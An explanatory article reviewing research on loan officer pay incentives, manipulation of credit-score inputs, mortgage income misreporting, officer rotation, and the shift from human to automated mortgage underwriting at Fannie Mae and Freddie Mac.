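Since the approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper, Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers on the bonus overlooked unfavourable soft information, such as doubts raised by an interview. The officers' decisions depended almost twice as much on outside credit scores as before, and about two-thirds less on their own risk ratings, which drew partly on interviews. This fits a theory by Heider and Inderst, in which a bank struggles to pay officers for bringing in loans and also get them to share what they learn about borrowers.

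The larger loans probably caused some of the defaults too. A business that could have repaid $250,000 may fail to repay $300,000, whatever its loan officer knew. This bank's default model failed only for loans larger than the borrower had requested. Neglected soft information therefore may not explain the whole increase in defaults.

The 2013 draft gave almost the opposite account of how officers used their discretion. It found that officers on the bonus relied more on their own opinions and less on outside scores. They also gave approved applicants better ratings, especially in borderline cases, where a good rating could decide the outcome. The researchers suspected them of using their discretion to get weak applications approved.

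The draft measures an officer's opinion as the part of the rating that recorded facts can't explain, while the later paper uses the whole rating. This difference may account for some of the disagreement, but the draft also reports that average ratings improved, whereas the later paper finds no change.

How the bank should respond depends on which version is right. If officers ignored their doubts, the bank could ask them to record those doubts and give the doubts more weight. But if officers inflated their ratings, giving the ratings more weight would lead to more bad loans. In both versions, the ratings from officers on the bonus were of little or no use for predicting default.

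### The same applications under different pay

At the US bank, officers interviewed their own applicants, so no two of them judged the same person with the same information. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) solved this problem by giving real applications that a lender had already processed to 206 Indian loan officers, who typically had ten years' experience. Because they knew how the loans had turned out, the researchers could pay officers based on those outcomes at the end of each session.

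Their baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, 10 for rejecting an application and nothing for approving a loan that defaulted. An officer who cared only about the money would approve anyone with less than a 50% chance of default. Volume pay rewarded every approval, whether or not the borrower repaid. Strong performance pay rewarded repaid loans and deducted 100 rupees for each default. The table compares these two schemes with the baseline, under which officers approved 71% of applications.

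| Change from the baseline | Volume pay | Strong performance pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of applications approved | +8 points | 0 to −4 points |
| Share of bad loans approved | large increase | −11 points |
| Profit per approved loan | down by as much as $320 | up by $149 to $176 |
| Sections of the file read, when free | no clear change | +0.4 |
| Sections read, when each cost 3 rupees | no clear change | +0.8 to +1.2 |

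Strong performance pay mainly helped officers avoid bad loans, without making them reject many more applications. Officers paid by loan volume still rejected some applicants, even though doing so cost the officers money. Cole and colleagues think these officers cared about their reputations.

Officers also rated each applicant's risk. The ratings didn't affect their pay, and the researchers told them that the staff running the sessions never looked at the ratings. But officers on volume pay still rated the same files as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the paper's main results and up to 0.3 in its introduction. They may have read less critically, wanted their ratings to match their approvals, or persuaded themselves that the loans were good. A bank that compared branches by officers' ratings could therefore mistake a volume-pay branch's riskier loans for safer ones.

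A real bank can't copy the most successful scheme exactly, because it has to wait to see which borrowers default. When the researchers delayed strong performance pay by three months, officers bought about 1.7 fewer sections of each file, eliminating the gain in effort. The paper's introduction gives a smaller drop in effort, of 5% to 14%. Profit per loan also seemed to fall, but that could be chance. Delay made volume pay less harmful, presumably because a distant bonus was less tempting. In another test, giving officers 200 rupees at the start, which they could lose by approving bad loans, had no clear effect on effort or profit.

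The stakes were small, averaging about an hour and a half's wages per session, and officers couldn't contact the applicants, so the experiment doesn't show how pay affects the search for soft information. The Chinese small-business lender provides some evidence on that. Some kinds of soft information became more valuable after the lender began counting defaults in July 2024, but it made other changes around the same time.

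### Why officers report bad news before a colleague takes over

An officer who approved a loan against the score's advice has a reason to hide signs that the loan is going bad, even if she has no bonus at stake. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied this problem at a multinational bank in Argentina. The bank's officers recommended how much to lend to each firm and then rated the firm's risk every month. The bank's policy was to give each firm a new officer after about three years.

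In the researchers' model, bad news affects an officer's reputation in two ways. It suggests that she lent badly, but reporting it shows that she is good at noticing trouble. Suppose the bank thinks half its officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans are sound 68% of the time, and she notices 65% of the unsound ones. For an unskilled officer, the figures are 32% and 35%. If an officer reports trouble, the chance that she is skilled is

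(0.32 × 0.65) ÷ (0.32 × 0.65 + 0.68 × 0.35) = 47%.

The table gives the bank's opinion of her in each case, assuming it expects officers to report whatever they notice.

| What the bank hears | Chance that she is skilled |
| --- | --- |
| She reports trouble | 47% |
| She reports nothing and keeps the firm | 51% |
| She reports nothing, and neither does her successor | 58% |
| She reports nothing, but her successor reports trouble | 20% |

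A loan officer who expects to keep a firm looks better if she stays silent about its trouble. But if a successor with an even chance of noticing the trouble is due to take over, staying silent gives her an average of 39%, so she should report it herself.

The bank's ratings followed this pattern, according to Hertzberg and colleagues' 2008 draft. By the end of an officer's second year with a firm, her ratings no longer distinguished the safest firms, rated 1, from those rated 2. By the end of the third year, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default within a year than those rated 1. Both comparisons account for how other banks rated the same firms at the time.

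The bank's computer rating, which was based only on facts such as accounts and repayment history, didn't become more accurate in the third year, so the firms probably hadn't become easier to judge. Officers who ended up keeping their firms showed the same improvement before the three-year point, which suggests that the prospect of a successor was enough to cause it.

Officers had reason to worry about their careers. Those who downgraded a firm in their third year with it went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, while those who did so in their first six months suffered no harm. When a successor revealed the bad news, the previous officer's career suffered two to four times as much as if she had reported it herself. That comparison may exaggerate the penalty for silence, because the problems officers left for their successors may have been worse. The oldest quarter of officers didn't change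 their ratings before a rotation, perhaps because they had already established their reputations.

An officer who overrides a score is therefore a poor judge of how that decision is turning out. A colleague who had no part in it is more likely to report a problem early.

### What a bank can lose by rotating its officers

Rotation gives borrowers a new officer who doesn't know them. *Do relationships matter?* (2014), by Drexler and Schoar, examined what happened at a Chilean bank when loan officers were absent or left. Borrowers whose officers were on leave were less likely to get a new loan from the bank, and more likely to apply elsewhere or miss payments. These effects were smaller when the bank knew about the absence in advance, as with maternity leave. Planned rotation should therefore do less harm than a sudden departure, although the credit union study found that written notes don't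 fully replace an officer's own knowledge.

Borrowers fared worst when the bank had fired their officer. New lending to them fell sharply, their interest rates rose and many more of them missed payments. A new officer had good reason to report her predecessor's bad loans, so some of these problems may have existed before she took over. A rise in reported problems after a change of officer therefore isn't necessarily evidence that the change caused them.

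Rotation can also make officers less careful. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that when a loan passes from one officer to another and then fails, managers may not know whom to blame. If most of the information is soft, managers can't check what each officer did, so both officers have less reason to work hard. Rotation should work better where managers have enough hard information to assign responsibility. An officer who expects to lose a borrower in three years may also spend less time getting to know that borrower. Hertzberg and colleagues acknowledge these costs, and their results don't show whether three years is the best interval.

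### Using scores and reviews to check officers

A credit score can make people work harder as well as give them information. In a randomised trial at a Colombian bank, described in *The Technological and Agency Effects of IT* (2012), Paravisini and Schoar varied whether the credit committees deciding on small business loans received applicants' scores. The scores made committees more productive. Committee members also put in more effort when they expected a score but hadn't yet seen it, so the information in the score can't explain the whole improvement. A likely reason is that a score makes it easier for managers to see whether a committee has done its job.

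If lending improves after a bank introduces a score, some of the gain may come from loan officers working harder. The bank could lose that part of the gain if it made decisions by score alone.

Reviewing officers' files may do less to improve their judgement. Defaults rose at the US bank that paid for volume, even though a branch manager already had to agree to each loan and officers could lose their bonus if reviewers found fault with more than 5% of their approvals. If officers kept quiet about doubts from interviews, a reviewer reading the file could not have known about them.

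Taking away loan officers' discretion doesn't solve the problem of paying them by loan volume either. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* that officers can still change the information that goes into the score.

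## How do loan officers and brokers alter the inputs to a credit score?

A bank that makes every decision by score can leave its staff a lot of discretion, because someone has to enter each applicant's income, debts and savings. A loan officer who both sells the loan and enters those figures can alter them to change the score instead of overruling it, and the bank's records will show no override. Researchers found that this was widespread at a bank that paid its officers by loan volume. During the US housing boom, many mortgage applications listed incomes or savings that nobody had checked and that were probably exaggerated.

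### Why a score can rise after a rejection

Suppose the cutoff is 200 and an applicant scores 192. The loan officer changes an entry, which raises the score to 203. She may have corrected an error, such as a monthly income typed as $3,000 when his payslips show $3,900. In that case, the second score is the better guide to his risk. She may have reported selectively, by adding his weekend earnings but leaving out money he owes his brother. Everything she entered is true, but the score is too high. Or she may have falsified the application by entering $3,900 with nothing to support it. If the bank keeps only the final version, it can't tell which of these happened.

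Corrections help the bank even if officers look for errors only in rejected applications. Take 100 applicants near the cutoff, half of whom should pass, and suppose typing errors put ten from each half on the wrong side of the cutoff. The software approves 50 people, ten of them wrongly. If officers then fix every error among the rejected applications, the software approves 60 people, still only ten of them wrongly.

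Repeated attempts do more damage when an entry is partly a matter of opinion, such as a household's living costs. Suppose the applicant's true score is 192, and honest estimates of his costs produce scores that vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. He has a 21% chance of reaching 200 with one estimate. If his officer makes three independent estimates, each of which she could defend, and submits the most favourable, his chance rises to 51%.

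### What officers did after a failed score

In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications at a bank that calculated its ratings from hard information alone. A cutoff determined which applications passed, and officers' pay depended on how much they lent.

In their 2013 working paper, the researchers examined how often officers rescored the same application. Officers made more attempts when the first score fell just short of the cutoff than when it just passed. Honest mistakes should be about equally common just above and just below the cutoff, so officers were evidently reacting to the result. When the bank changed the cutoff, officers also made more attempts to get loans over the new one.

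Officers who rechecked rejected applications for errors could have produced the same pattern. But loans with more attempts were more likely to default, which is stronger evidence of manipulation. If officers had only been correcting errors, their borrowers should have repaid about as often as others with the same final score.

A bank that saves every scoring attempt can test this by checking whether the first or the last score predicted defaults better. Suppose officers changed the inputs on 400 loans that had initially failed. The original scores predicted a 16% default rate, or 64 defaults, and the new scores predicted 11%, or 44. If 62 borrowers default, the original scores were about right. With the payoffs used earlier, the bank loses $99 per loan instead of earning the $162 it expected from the new scores. A total near 44 would suggest that the officers were mostly correcting errors.

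In their 2020 article, Berg and colleagues found that officers generally manipulated the ratings, but those with weak sales did so more towards the end of the year. There is no obvious reason why typing errors would depend on an officer's sales. The researchers estimate that the volume incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (its profit as a share of the owners' money) by 1.5 percentage points. If the return would otherwise have been 10%, the bank lost about a seventh of its profit.

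These results mean that a low override rate is weak evidence that officers are following the model. Banning overrides could even lead more officers to alter the inputs. An officer who can request an override has a legitimate way to argue for an applicant, and the bank can later check her reasons against his repayment. If the bank removes that option but still pays her by loan volume, she has more reason to change the income she enters for him. Berg and colleagues didn't compare banks that allow overrides with banks that ban them, so their work doesn't show how many officers would do this.

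### Too many figures just above a line

If no one adjusts the figures, about as many applicants should fall just above a threshold as just below it. A surplus just above and a shortage just below, which researchers call bunching, suggests that someone adjusted figures to move some applicants over the threshold.

Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more US mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above round numbers than just below them. Borrowers just above these thresholds were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind, in a sample where 20% did so on average. Among applicants whose assets nobody had verified, the difference was more than 40 points. Harmless rounding, such as writing $50,000 for $49,800 in savings, could explain why more figures fell just above round numbers, but it shouldn't make borrowers much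 worse at repaying.

Those gaps are surprisingly large, which makes the direction of the result more convincing than its size. Some people who reported assets just above a round number must really have had that much money, and including them should shrink the gap. If half of the people in that group had exaggerated, their delinquency rate would have to be about 50 points higher than everyone else's to produce a 25-point gap, and about 80 points higher to produce the gap among unverified applicants.

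A smaller gap can still conceal very risky borrowers. Suppose honest reporting would put 100 borrowers in the band just below a threshold and 100 in the band just above, but the lender sees 70 and 130. About 30 people have moved up. If honest borrowers default 10% of the time and the upper band defaults 15% of the time, the default rate among those who moved is

(130 × 15% − 100 × 10%) ÷ 30 = 32%.

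The lender can't tell the 30 dishonest borrowers from the 100 honest ones. It could treat everyone just above a round number as riskier, and Garmaise considers adding cues like this to a risk model. But that would penalise the honest borrowers too, and the cue would stop working once applicants learned about it.

The test is harder to use at a bank's own cutoff, because applicants just below it get no loan and so can't default. Garmaise could compare borrowers on both sides of his round numbers because those numbers weren't approval cutoffs. At a cutoff, the bank has to check whether loans just above it default more often than their scores predict.

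### Comparing stated income with an outside measure

Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, examined all 721,767 mortgages that a large US bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. Independent brokers, who earned commissions and worked with several lenders, brought in 72% of the loans. Correspondents, who had long-term and nearly exclusive relationships with the bank, supplied most of the others. About 70% of the loans were low-documentation, meaning the bank asked for reduced proof of the borrower's finances or none.

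The table shows how much more often some groups of loans became delinquent than others. The researchers estimated how much of each gap would disappear if both groups had the same recorded traits, such as credit score, income and loan size relative to the home's value.

| Comparison | Extra delinquency (percentage points) | Share explained by recorded traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correspondents' loans against the bank's own | 10.6 | almost all |
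| Brokers' loans against the bank's own | 14.3 | about three-quarters |
| Low documentation against full documentation | 5 to 8 | little or none |

Most of the trouble with brokers' loans was therefore visible in advance. Brokers brought in weaker applicants, and the bank accepted them. With low-documentation loans, the problem was information the bank hadn't recorded or had recorded wrongly.

Low-documentation borrowers with higher stated incomes were more likely to fall behind on their loans, the opposite of what a lender would expect and a sign of false figures. Jiang and colleagues predicted each borrower's income from other information and used the difference between stated and predicted income as a rough measure of exaggeration. If the prediction was $60,000 and the application listed $90,000, the difference was $30,000. Only this difference was linked to higher delinquency.

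The pattern was strongest for low-documentation loans from brokers. An increase of one standard deviation in the remainder raised delinquency by 4.0 percentage points, of which 1.4 points were a direct effect and the rest came through loan terms. Most of the increase in delinquency thus came from exaggerated incomes qualifying people for larger loans, so a bank that looks only for false approvals will miss much of it.

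The remainder also includes real income that the prediction missed, so it isn't a direct measure of lying. Real extra income should normally help people repay, which would work against the result. But a builder who earned unusually well during the housing boom might have a large remainder and later default without having lied. Jiang and colleagues therefore say only that falsification could explain about half the difference between low- and full-documentation loans.

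*Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* attributes most of the extra risk on low-documentation loans to borrowers who could have proved their income but chose not to, and who were more likely to exaggerate it. A lender could have learned something from that choice even without knowing anyone's true income.

The bank charged little extra for this risk. It charged 0.08 to 0.30 percentage points more for low-documentation loans, or at most $600 a year on a $200,000 loan, and almost nothing extra for loans from brokers. It also sold more than 85% of its loans, so other investors bore many of the losses.

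### Did overstated income drive the housing boom?

Mian and Sufi (2017), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, compared incomes on mortgage applications with tax records. For each zip code (a US postal area), they took the growth in home buyers' stated incomes between 2002 and 2005 and subtracted the growth in average income reported to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. If stated incomes rose 20% and incomes reported to the IRS rose 5%, the overstatement is 15 percentage points.

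Mian and Sufi found the largest gaps in zip codes with low incomes and low credit scores, where mortgage lending had also grown fastest. Independent measures of mortgage fraud were also high there. In their view, lenders expanded credit to people whose prospects weren't improving, and false incomes made the expansion look safer than it was.

In *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, Adelino, Schoar and Severino argue that lending during the boom grew among borrowers at all income levels, and that middle-class borrowers and people with good credit scores accounted for a growing share of the defaults. They think both buyers and lenders expected house prices to keep rising. Mian and Sufi reply that an analysis using stated incomes may count poor borrowers as middle-class if they exaggerated their incomes.

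Part of the dispute is over whether the gap between stated and taxed income measures fraud. Homebuyers aren't a random sample of an area's residents, so if richer households move in, buyers' incomes can rise much faster than the area's average without anyone lying. But Chicago Booth's *How Fraud Fueled the Housing Boom and Increased Poverty* reports a result that makes this less likely to be the full explanation. From 1991 to 2007, stated and taxed incomes grew together across areas, except on nonconforming loans (those outside the standards for government-backed mortgages) between 2002 and 2005, where the correlation was zero. Richer newcomers should have weakened the relationship for other loans too, unless they mostly took nonconforming ones.

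Mian and Sufi therefore have good evidence that overstatement was common in some poor neighbourhoods. False incomes are harder to blame for the growth in lending and defaults among people with high credit scores, because credit bureaus calculate those scores without using the income an applicant reports. Fraud could have been widespread in one part of the market while optimism about house prices contributed more to the growth in lending and defaults elsewhere.

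Some of the false information came from sources other than borrowers, brokers or loan officers. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found false information about borrowers' housing equity (the value of the home minus the debts secured on it) in 7% to 14% of mortgages that intermediaries sold to investors. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. The misstatements probably entered late in the chain of sales, so stricter checks on the original application wouldn't have caught them.

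### Controls on the data

A lender can prevent typing errors and much falsification by getting figures directly from a source with no interest in the loan, such as a payroll company, a tax authority or a credit bureau. This does less to prevent selective reporting, because credit bureaus have no record of the money an applicant owes his brother. Outside records can also be wrong, and a tax return may leave out cash earnings, so officers still need a way to add or dispute facts, ideally with a document that someone else can check.

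A change log lets a bank see how officers alter a score's inputs. For each scoring attempt, it should record the old and new entries, the score, the time, who made the change and why. The bank can then look for officers whose applications repeatedly end up just above the cutoff, or who make more changes as a bonus deadline approaches. It shouldn't punish officers just for making many changes, since careful officers may find more errors. It also shouldn't forbid second attempts, because applicants would then be wrongly rejected over typing mistakes. Checking a random sample of changes against the documents would distinguish corrections from false entries much sooner than waiting for defaults. The sample should also include applications that passed the first time, since officers have little reason to look for errors in them.

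False entries that stay in the records also make the next model less accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 borrowers who report $60,000 really earn it and default 5% of the time, while the other 20 earn less and default 15% of the time. A model trained on these records will predict a 7% default rate for people who report $60,000, so honest applicants will look riskier than they are. If exaggeration then spreads to half of the applicants who report $60,000, the group's true default rate will rise to 10% and the model will underestimate the risk.

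The bank could also have someone with no stake in the sale enter or verify the data. Having a second person only approve the officer's rating protects less. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that officers lending to small businesses proposed inflated ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers expected the inflation and partly reversed it. If reviewers routinely take a grade off every rating, an honest officer's client ends up a grade too low, and the officer learns to inflate ratings too. A reviewer who checks the bank statements doesn't have to guess how much to lower the rating.

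## How do US mortgage lenders divide decisions between software and underwriters?

On most US mortgage applications, software assesses credit risk first. People then check the facts it relied on and review some of the applications it doesn't approve. Lenders work this way largely because of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders and set conditions for the loans they accept. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae released software called Desktop Underwriter (DU), and Freddie Mac released its own, Loan Prospector. By 2002, about two-thirds of US mortgages went through one of these systems or a lender's own, according to *Automated Underwriting: Ten Years Later* (2006).

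### Underwriting before the mid-1990s

Underwriters used to compare each application with a set of limits known as knockout rules. These covered the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the home, and the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments. Freddie Mac normally limited housing payments to 28% of income and all debt payments to 36%.

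An applicant who met every limit was easy to approve. One who missed a limit might still get a loan if the underwriter found a compensating factor, such as a large down payment. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, explain that underwriters learned to make these judgements from older colleagues. They had little chance to learn from their own mistakes, because few mortgages default. If an underwriter approved 300 loans a year and 2% defaulted, that would be only six defaults, most of them years later.

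The limits also missed applicants with several modest weaknesses that together made a loan too risky, as Freddie Mac executive Ann Schnare said in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*.

Lenders first tried programming computers to copy their underwriters, but the designers hardly considered whether the underwriters' reasoning was sound. By 1995 people in the industry seriously doubted the accuracy of these systems. Statistical models of past defaults worked better, especially once they included credit scores. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with a FICO score (the best-known US credit score) below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660.

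### Underwriters against a one-page worksheet

Freddie Mac turned its default models into a form called the Gold Measure Worksheet, which added up "risk units" for each loan, and a loan with 15 or fewer passed. A 10% down payment, a fixed interest rate and two or three months' savings added no units. If a borrower with all three had debt payments above 50.5% of his income, he got 30 units, but a FICO score above 790 took off 16, so he passed with 14. A similar borrower with a score of 640 got 17 units and failed, even if his debt payments were below 32.6% of his income. The old debt limits would have favoured the second borrower.

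Foote and colleagues retell a comparison of the worksheet and human underwriters from Straka's *A Shift in the Mortgage Landscape* (2000). Freddie Mac had bought about 1,000 loans from one lender under a programme for lower-income borrowers, and its quality checks suggested that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Scoring 700 of them with the worksheet took a few hours. Underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000.

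The worksheet and the underwriters each passed about half the loans, but often not the same ones. Over the first three years, the loans that failed the worksheet had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those that passed, and nine times the rate of payments 30 days late. Straka compared the underwriters' review to flipping coins, because the loans they failed did about as well as the ones they passed.

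In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), Gates, Perry and Zorn tested two versions of Loan Prospector on loans from the same purchase. The table shows their results, which Gates, Waldron and Zorn reprinted in *Automated Underwriting* (2003). Delinquency means falling 90 days behind on payments, and 1.00 is the average for all the loans.

| Underwriters | Loan Prospector | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency, 1995 version | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency, 2000 version |
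| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

The loans that underwriters accepted but the 1995 version of the software did not would have been low-side overrides if underwriters could have overruled it. Those loans performed no better than loans that neither accepted. Loans that the software accepted but underwriters questioned performed as well as loans that both accepted, so the underwriters' doubts were no more useful than their approvals.

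But this contest compared separate predictions, like the ones Meehl reviewed. The underwriters reread the files of completed loans, so they could probably learn little new from the borrowers. An underwriter at the original lender had also approved each loan. Any applicants that underwriter turned away because of worrying explanations for their debts are missing from the contest, so it doesn't measure the benefit of rejecting them.

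The 2000 version of Freddie Mac's software accepted 87% of the loans, and those loans had a delinquency rate 0.70 times the average. The underwriters accepted 52%, with a delinquency rate 1.04 times the average. Better prediction made some of the extra approvals possible, but Freddie Mac had also loosened its cutoff. If the 2000 version accepted every loan the 1995 version did, the loans it added were delinquent at about 1.2 times the average rate. The 1995 version is the fairer test of prediction because the developers of the 2000 version could have used repayment data from the same period.

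Gates, Perry and Zorn also reported that Loan Prospector predicted default better than underwriters did for both minority and other borrowers, and that approval rates rose with each improved version, particularly for minority families. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac and used its data. The company had an interest in a favorable result because it had assured a US senator in 1996 that the software would benefit borrowers. The large gap in delinquency is hard to explain by the researchers' bias alone, but it comes from about 1,000 loans made by one lender.

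In their follow-up, Gates and colleagues ran three versions of the software on applications from 2002. The acceptance rate for low- and moderate-income households rose from about 52% with the 1995 version to 83% with the 2002 version, while the rate for other households rose from 70% to 90%. These figures don't measure how well the additional applicants would repay.

Other models may approve fewer applicants. Collins, Harvey and Nigro (2002), in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, studied a bank with its own scoring model and found that applying the model strictly led to more denials among low- and moderate-income households.

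### Faster decisions and larger loans

During the refinancing boom of 1992–93, approved loans took an average of two months to close. Foote and colleagues measured the time from application to closing and found that it fell sharply for refinanced loans between 1995 and 1998. It later rose, but by the time they wrote it was still about 10 business days shorter than before 1995. They found no such fall for home purchases, where buyers and sellers often choose a closing date to suit their move. A Fannie Mae study estimated that lenders that ran the software at the point of sale saved about $1,300 a loan, according to Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002). Fannie Mae was promoting its own system, so the true saving may be smaller.

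The software also let people borrow more relative to their incomes. Foote and colleagues quote a 1996 article about Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. Her payments would take nearly 45% of her income, or about $710 a month, when the usual limit was 28%, or $443. The software approved her, and she had a decision in three days.

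Lenders could relax the limit because debt-to-income ratios had proved to be weak predictors of default. Foote and colleagues argue that people usually default after a setback such as losing a job, when they also owe more than the home is worth and so can't clear the debt by selling it. A borrower who loses his whole income can't keep up his payments for long, whether those payments used to take 28% of it or 45%. A larger down payment offers more protection because it makes him more likely to be able to sell the home and repay the loan.

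The relationship may be weak partly because of selective labels. Underwriters may have approved people with high debts only when they noticed something reassuring, such as an unusually secure job.

According to Foote and colleagues, the looser limits mainly helped young people with some college education buy homes sooner, and had modest effects on the housing market as a whole. A Dallas Fed working paper, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, finds much larger effects. It estimates that lenders that adopted Loan Prospector increased their lending at high loan-to-income ratios by about 18%, and that the new standards can explain more than half of the growth in US house prices between 1993 and 2002. The house-price estimate is less certain than the lending estimate because it assumes that later adopters responded as the first ones did. Still, a lenient setting in Loan Prospector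 affected more applicants than a lenient underwriter could, because lenders across the country used the software.

### How an application moves through the system

Suppose a couple want to borrow $270,000 to buy a $300,000 house. A loan officer enters their income, debts, savings and the details of the loan and the house. DU combines these with the couple's credit reports, including how their debts have changed over time and, where available, whether they paid their rent on time.

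Fannie Mae's guide for lenders lists four possible results from Desktop Underwriter (DU), its automated underwriting software. "Approve/Eligible" means that the risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's other requirements. "Approve/Ineligible" means that the risk is acceptable but the loan fails at least one of those requirements. "Refer with Caution" means that the risk is too high for DU to approve, and "Out of Scope" means that DU can't assess that kind of loan.

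Someone at the lender still has to check an approved file. For example, a loan officer might enter an income of $7,000 a month and debt payments of $2,800, a debt-to-income ratio of 40%. If the underwriter then finds that $800 of the income was overtime that has ended, the ratio rises to 45%, and she has to correct the entry and run the software again, which may change the result. This check matters because DU's approval is only as reliable as the entries, and staff and brokers have often had reasons to exaggerate them.

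If DU refers the couple's application instead, an underwriter can look for an error in the credit report or an explanation for missed payments, such as a long illness. Loan Prospector's "caution" rating similarly required the lender to do more screening before Freddie Mac would buy the loan. It is therefore debatable whether approving a referred loan counts as an override. The same is true of analysts' decisions at banks that send them applications with borderline scores.

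A referral can still end in rejection because the lender doesn't want to pay for a manual review. Supporters of scoring hoped it would free underwriters to work on difficult applications, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*. But Gates and colleagues cite a Bank of America executive who warned in 2003 that manual work was reducing profits and that lenders should use the software for as many borrowers as possible, including riskier ones.

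### Why lenders set stricter limits of their own

A lender may reject an applicant whose loan Fannie Mae would have bought, because a mistake could leave the lender with the loss. When a lender sells a loan, it promises that the loan meets the buyer's rules. If it doesn't, the buyer can make the lender buy it back.

Suppose a lender earns $2,000 by making and selling a mortgage, and loses $80,000 if it has to take back one that has defaulted. If p is the chance of default and q is the chance that a defaulted loan comes back, its expected profit is

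2,000 − 80,000 × p × q.

If a fifth of defaulted loans are returned to the lender, it breaks even at a default risk of 12.5%, but if half are returned, the break-even risk falls to 5%, even though Fannie Mae's standard hasn't changed. More careful checking lowers the share returned, so a lender with good underwriters can accept riskier borrowers and still break even.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac demanded more of these repurchases after house prices fell in the late 2000s, and lenders began following their rules more closely. *Pressing Challenges in Housing Finance* (2016), from the US housing department (HUD), described lenders' credit standards as overly strict and listed manual underwriting as one way to reach creditworthy people those standards excluded. Fannie Mae has since reduced some of the risk to lenders. In November 2025 it announced that lenders using DU would get relief if certain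 debts the borrower hadn't disclosed were discovered after closing (WBK, *Fannie Mae Announces Updates to Selling Guide*).

When a lender turns down an approved applicant because of its own minimum score, that is a policy override rather than an underwriter's judgement.

### Why borrowers just above 620 defaulted more

In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders, advising them to review applicants with lower FICO scores more closely. Applicants with scores above 660 needed only a basic review, and those between 620 and 660 needed a more comprehensive one. Below 620, underwriters were to examine the credit history in particular detail and treat the score as a strong sign that the applicant was unwilling to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. Fannie Mae recommended the same cutoffs within a few months.

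Researchers later found groups of loans in which borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it. Closer review of applicants below 620 could cause this. Suppose 100 people apply with a score of 619 and 100 with a score of 621, and 12 in each group would default if approved. The lender approves everyone at 621, so 12% of them default. At 619, an underwriter looks more closely and rejects ten people, five of whom would have defaulted. Of the 90 approved, seven default, or 7.8%.

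Researchers disagree about why lenders looked less closely at borrowers with credit scores above 620. Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, argued that lenders had less reason to screen these borrowers because their loans were easier to securitise, or bundle and sell to investors. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argued that lenders were following their own cutoff rules, which they had adopted in response to guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

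Freddie Mac's 1995 letter supports Bubb and Kaufman's account of where the cutoff came from, since it advised lenders to review applicants below 620 more closely. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, defaults should jump at 620 even where loans above that score were no easier to sell than loans below it. But the letter doesn't show that securitisation was harmless. A lender that planned to keep its loans might have reviewed someone at 621 just as carefully as someone at 619, whatever Freddie Mac recommended.

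Both explanations depend on closer review having kept out some borrowers who would have defaulted. That is more favourable to underwriters than the result of Freddie Mac's contest, perhaps because an underwriter deciding on a new application can still ask the borrower for documents and explanations. The extra review may not have been profitable, though, since in the example it also turned away five people who would have repaid.

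### Minimum scores and manual review in 2026

DU used to require a FICO score of at least 620, or an average of at least 620 for several borrowers, even if its model rated the loan as safe. Fannie Mae dropped this rule for applications created on or after 16 November 2025, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). Freddie Mac had already dropped its own minimum. The table shows the minimums that remain in Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026).

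| Type of loan | Minimum credit score |
| --- | --- |
| Assessed by DU | None |
| Manually underwritten, fixed interest rate | 620 |
| Manually underwritten, adjustable rate | 640 |
| Insured or guaranteed by a federal agency | 620 |

The minimums for manual underwriting have a few exceptions, such as loans where no borrower has a credit score. Manual underwriters must also stay within limits that depend on the size of the down payment, the borrower's debts and the purpose of the loan.

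These rules give the software more freedom than the underwriter. DU can approve a borrower with a score of 597, but if it refers him to an underwriter, the underwriter usually can't approve the loan for sale to Fannie Mae, however good the borrower's explanation. The borrower would then need a lender willing to keep the loan or sell it elsewhere.

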